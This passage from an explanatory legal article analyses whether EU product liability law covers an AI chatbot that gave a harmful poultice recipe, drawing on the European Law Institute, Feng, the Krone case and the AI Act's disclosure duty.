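The fourth step is the hardest. Her lawyers could have an expert put the same question to the chatbot 200 times. If it answered "hours" 150 times, they could argue that the error was built into the model and that a simple test would have found it. If it answered "hours" only once, the developer could reply that everybody knows chatbots occasionally make mistakes. She might still win by showing that the chatbot often confused units in medical answers, since the court has to judge the chatbot and not just one reply. The developer's own test results would be useful, and she could ask the court to order the developer to disclose them.

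Causation looks easier to prove here than in Winters's case. The woman who used the poultice did what the chatbot told her, the injury followed within hours, and leaving the horseradish on for only a few minutes would probably have done no harm. But the European Law Institute warns that causation can be hard to prove when software only prompts a person to make a harmful decision. The developer might also argue that she should have removed the poultice when it began to hurt. If a court agreed that she was careless, it could reduce or refuse her compensation.

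So the result depends first on whether the mistake is in the information or in the way the software works. If it is in the way the software works, she has an arguable claim, and her success depends mostly on whether the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

### What legal scholars say

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that proposes legal reforms, uses its own horseradish examples to make this distinction. In each, a social media platform shows a user a poultice recipe that gives the time as eight hours instead of eight minutes.

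| How the wrong time reached the user | The institute's view |
|---|---|
| Someone made a typing error in a post, and the platform displayed the post unchanged | Mere information, as in a newspaper |
| The platform's AI system generated the recipe from several sources | The AI system caused the injury, and the platform is liable as its manufacturer |
| Several people posted the recipe, most of them with the right time, but a badly trained AI system showed only the wrong version | The AI system's choice caused the injury, so the protection for mere information does not apply |

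On this view, the woman in Vienna can sue, because the chatbot generated the recipe. The Munich court reasoned similarly about Google's AI summaries, noting that they had their own wording. But many chatbots now search the web, and one might quote the old *Kronen-Zeitung* column word for word. That would resemble the typing error in the first row, or the third row if the chatbot had passed over better sources. If developers were never liable for quotations, they would have a reason to make chatbots copy text instead of checking it.

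The institute also separates software from services, because the directive doesn't cover services as such. It suggests asking who uses the software, based on who chooses it, decides when to run it, enters the input and checks the output. Someone who asks a chatbot at home does all four, so the chatbot is a product. If a pharmacist consults a chatbot and then advises a customer, the pharmacist is the user and the customer receives a service. The customer could still sue the chatbot's developer over a defect, but would have to bring any claim against the pharmacist under other law.

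A chatbot on the pharmacy's website is harder to classify, because the pharmacy chose the software but the customer types the questions and nobody else checks the answers. The institute describes its criteria as tentative until the Court of Justice rules. Even if the court called the whole arrangement a service, a pharmacy that built its own chatbot might be liable as the manufacturer. In *Veedfald*, the court applied product liability to a hospital operator that had made a defective fluid for its own kidney transplants.

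In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng takes a narrower view, arguing that the directive covers defects in the product itself, so AI outputs are not products. Feng would instead hold developers liable for negligence, with duties that depend largely on whether they know about a specific problem. The paper concerns copyright and personality rights, where a rights-holder can report an infringing output and the developer can block it. That approach would do little for the first person burned by following a recipe, although Feng would expect more active monitoring where the risk is higher.

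Feng's point about outputs doesn't rule out the institute's approach. Even if the recipe is not a product, the woman in Vienna can still use it as evidence that the chatbot is defective.

MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* notes that AI companies could still rely on *Krone*, but that the argument may fail because *Krone* was a much simpler case about a newspaper, while an AI model could count as a component of another product. The companies' best argument is perhaps that it would be strange to hold a chatbot's developer liable without fault when a newspaper that printed the same words would not be. They can add that the directive's reference to AI systems would still have a purpose, since it would cover the AI in a car or a medical device.

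The institute has the better case, at least for text that a chatbot generates itself. In *Krone*, the newspaper accurately printed a column that already contained the mistake, whereas in the Vienna example the chatbot's own processing introduced the wrong time into the recipe. The developer can also look for such errors before releasing the chatbot, which is one of the usual reasons for making manufacturers liable without fault. But only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and it may not do so for years, because someone first has to be injured by a product that the new rules cover.

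### Knowing that it is an AI

Separately, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that users learn they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

This helps someone who might mistake a customer-service chatbot for an employee, or "Emilie" for a real psychiatrist. But a notice that an adviser is an AI gives no information about how often it is right. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the people who talked to GPT-5 usually followed it, although nearly all of them guessed it was a program. Winters also knew he was using ChatGPT.

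Even if the company broke Article 50, that would probably not help the woman in Vienna prove a defect. The directive's presumption applies only when a company breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is not meant to prevent skin injuries. If the chatbot had told her it was an AI and then given her the same recipe, the company would have complied with Article 50 and she would still have been hurt.

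### What remains for national law

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove but would not have made companies liable without fault. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a court would have presumed causation only if claimants showed that the defendant had broken a relevant law, that its negligence had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The proposal would also have made evidence easier to get.

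The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). National law therefore still governs most claims outside the product directive, including claims for purely financial losses or damaged reputations and claims against professionals who pass on bad advice. If courts decide that a chatbot's answers are mere information, people injured by them will also depend on national law.

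A claimant who has to prove fault may struggle to do so. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that the maker of a mental health chatbot would probably not be negligent if the chatbot departed radically from its purpose and advised someone to harm themselves. That seems too generous to the maker if ordinary testing would have revealed the danger, but the claimant would have to prove that it would have. Because the directive was withdrawn, the help claimants get with proving this will vary from country to country.

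Claims under the product directive will vary less, because member states may make its rules stricter or more lenient only where it allows them to. For example, they can remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. They also keep their own standards of proof and ways of calculating damages, so compensation for the same burn could differ between Vienna and Lisbon.

Each member state has to tell the Commission when it has put the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, people injured there generally can't rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't apply a statute to software if it clearly excludes software. The injured person may then have a claim against the state for failing to act in time.
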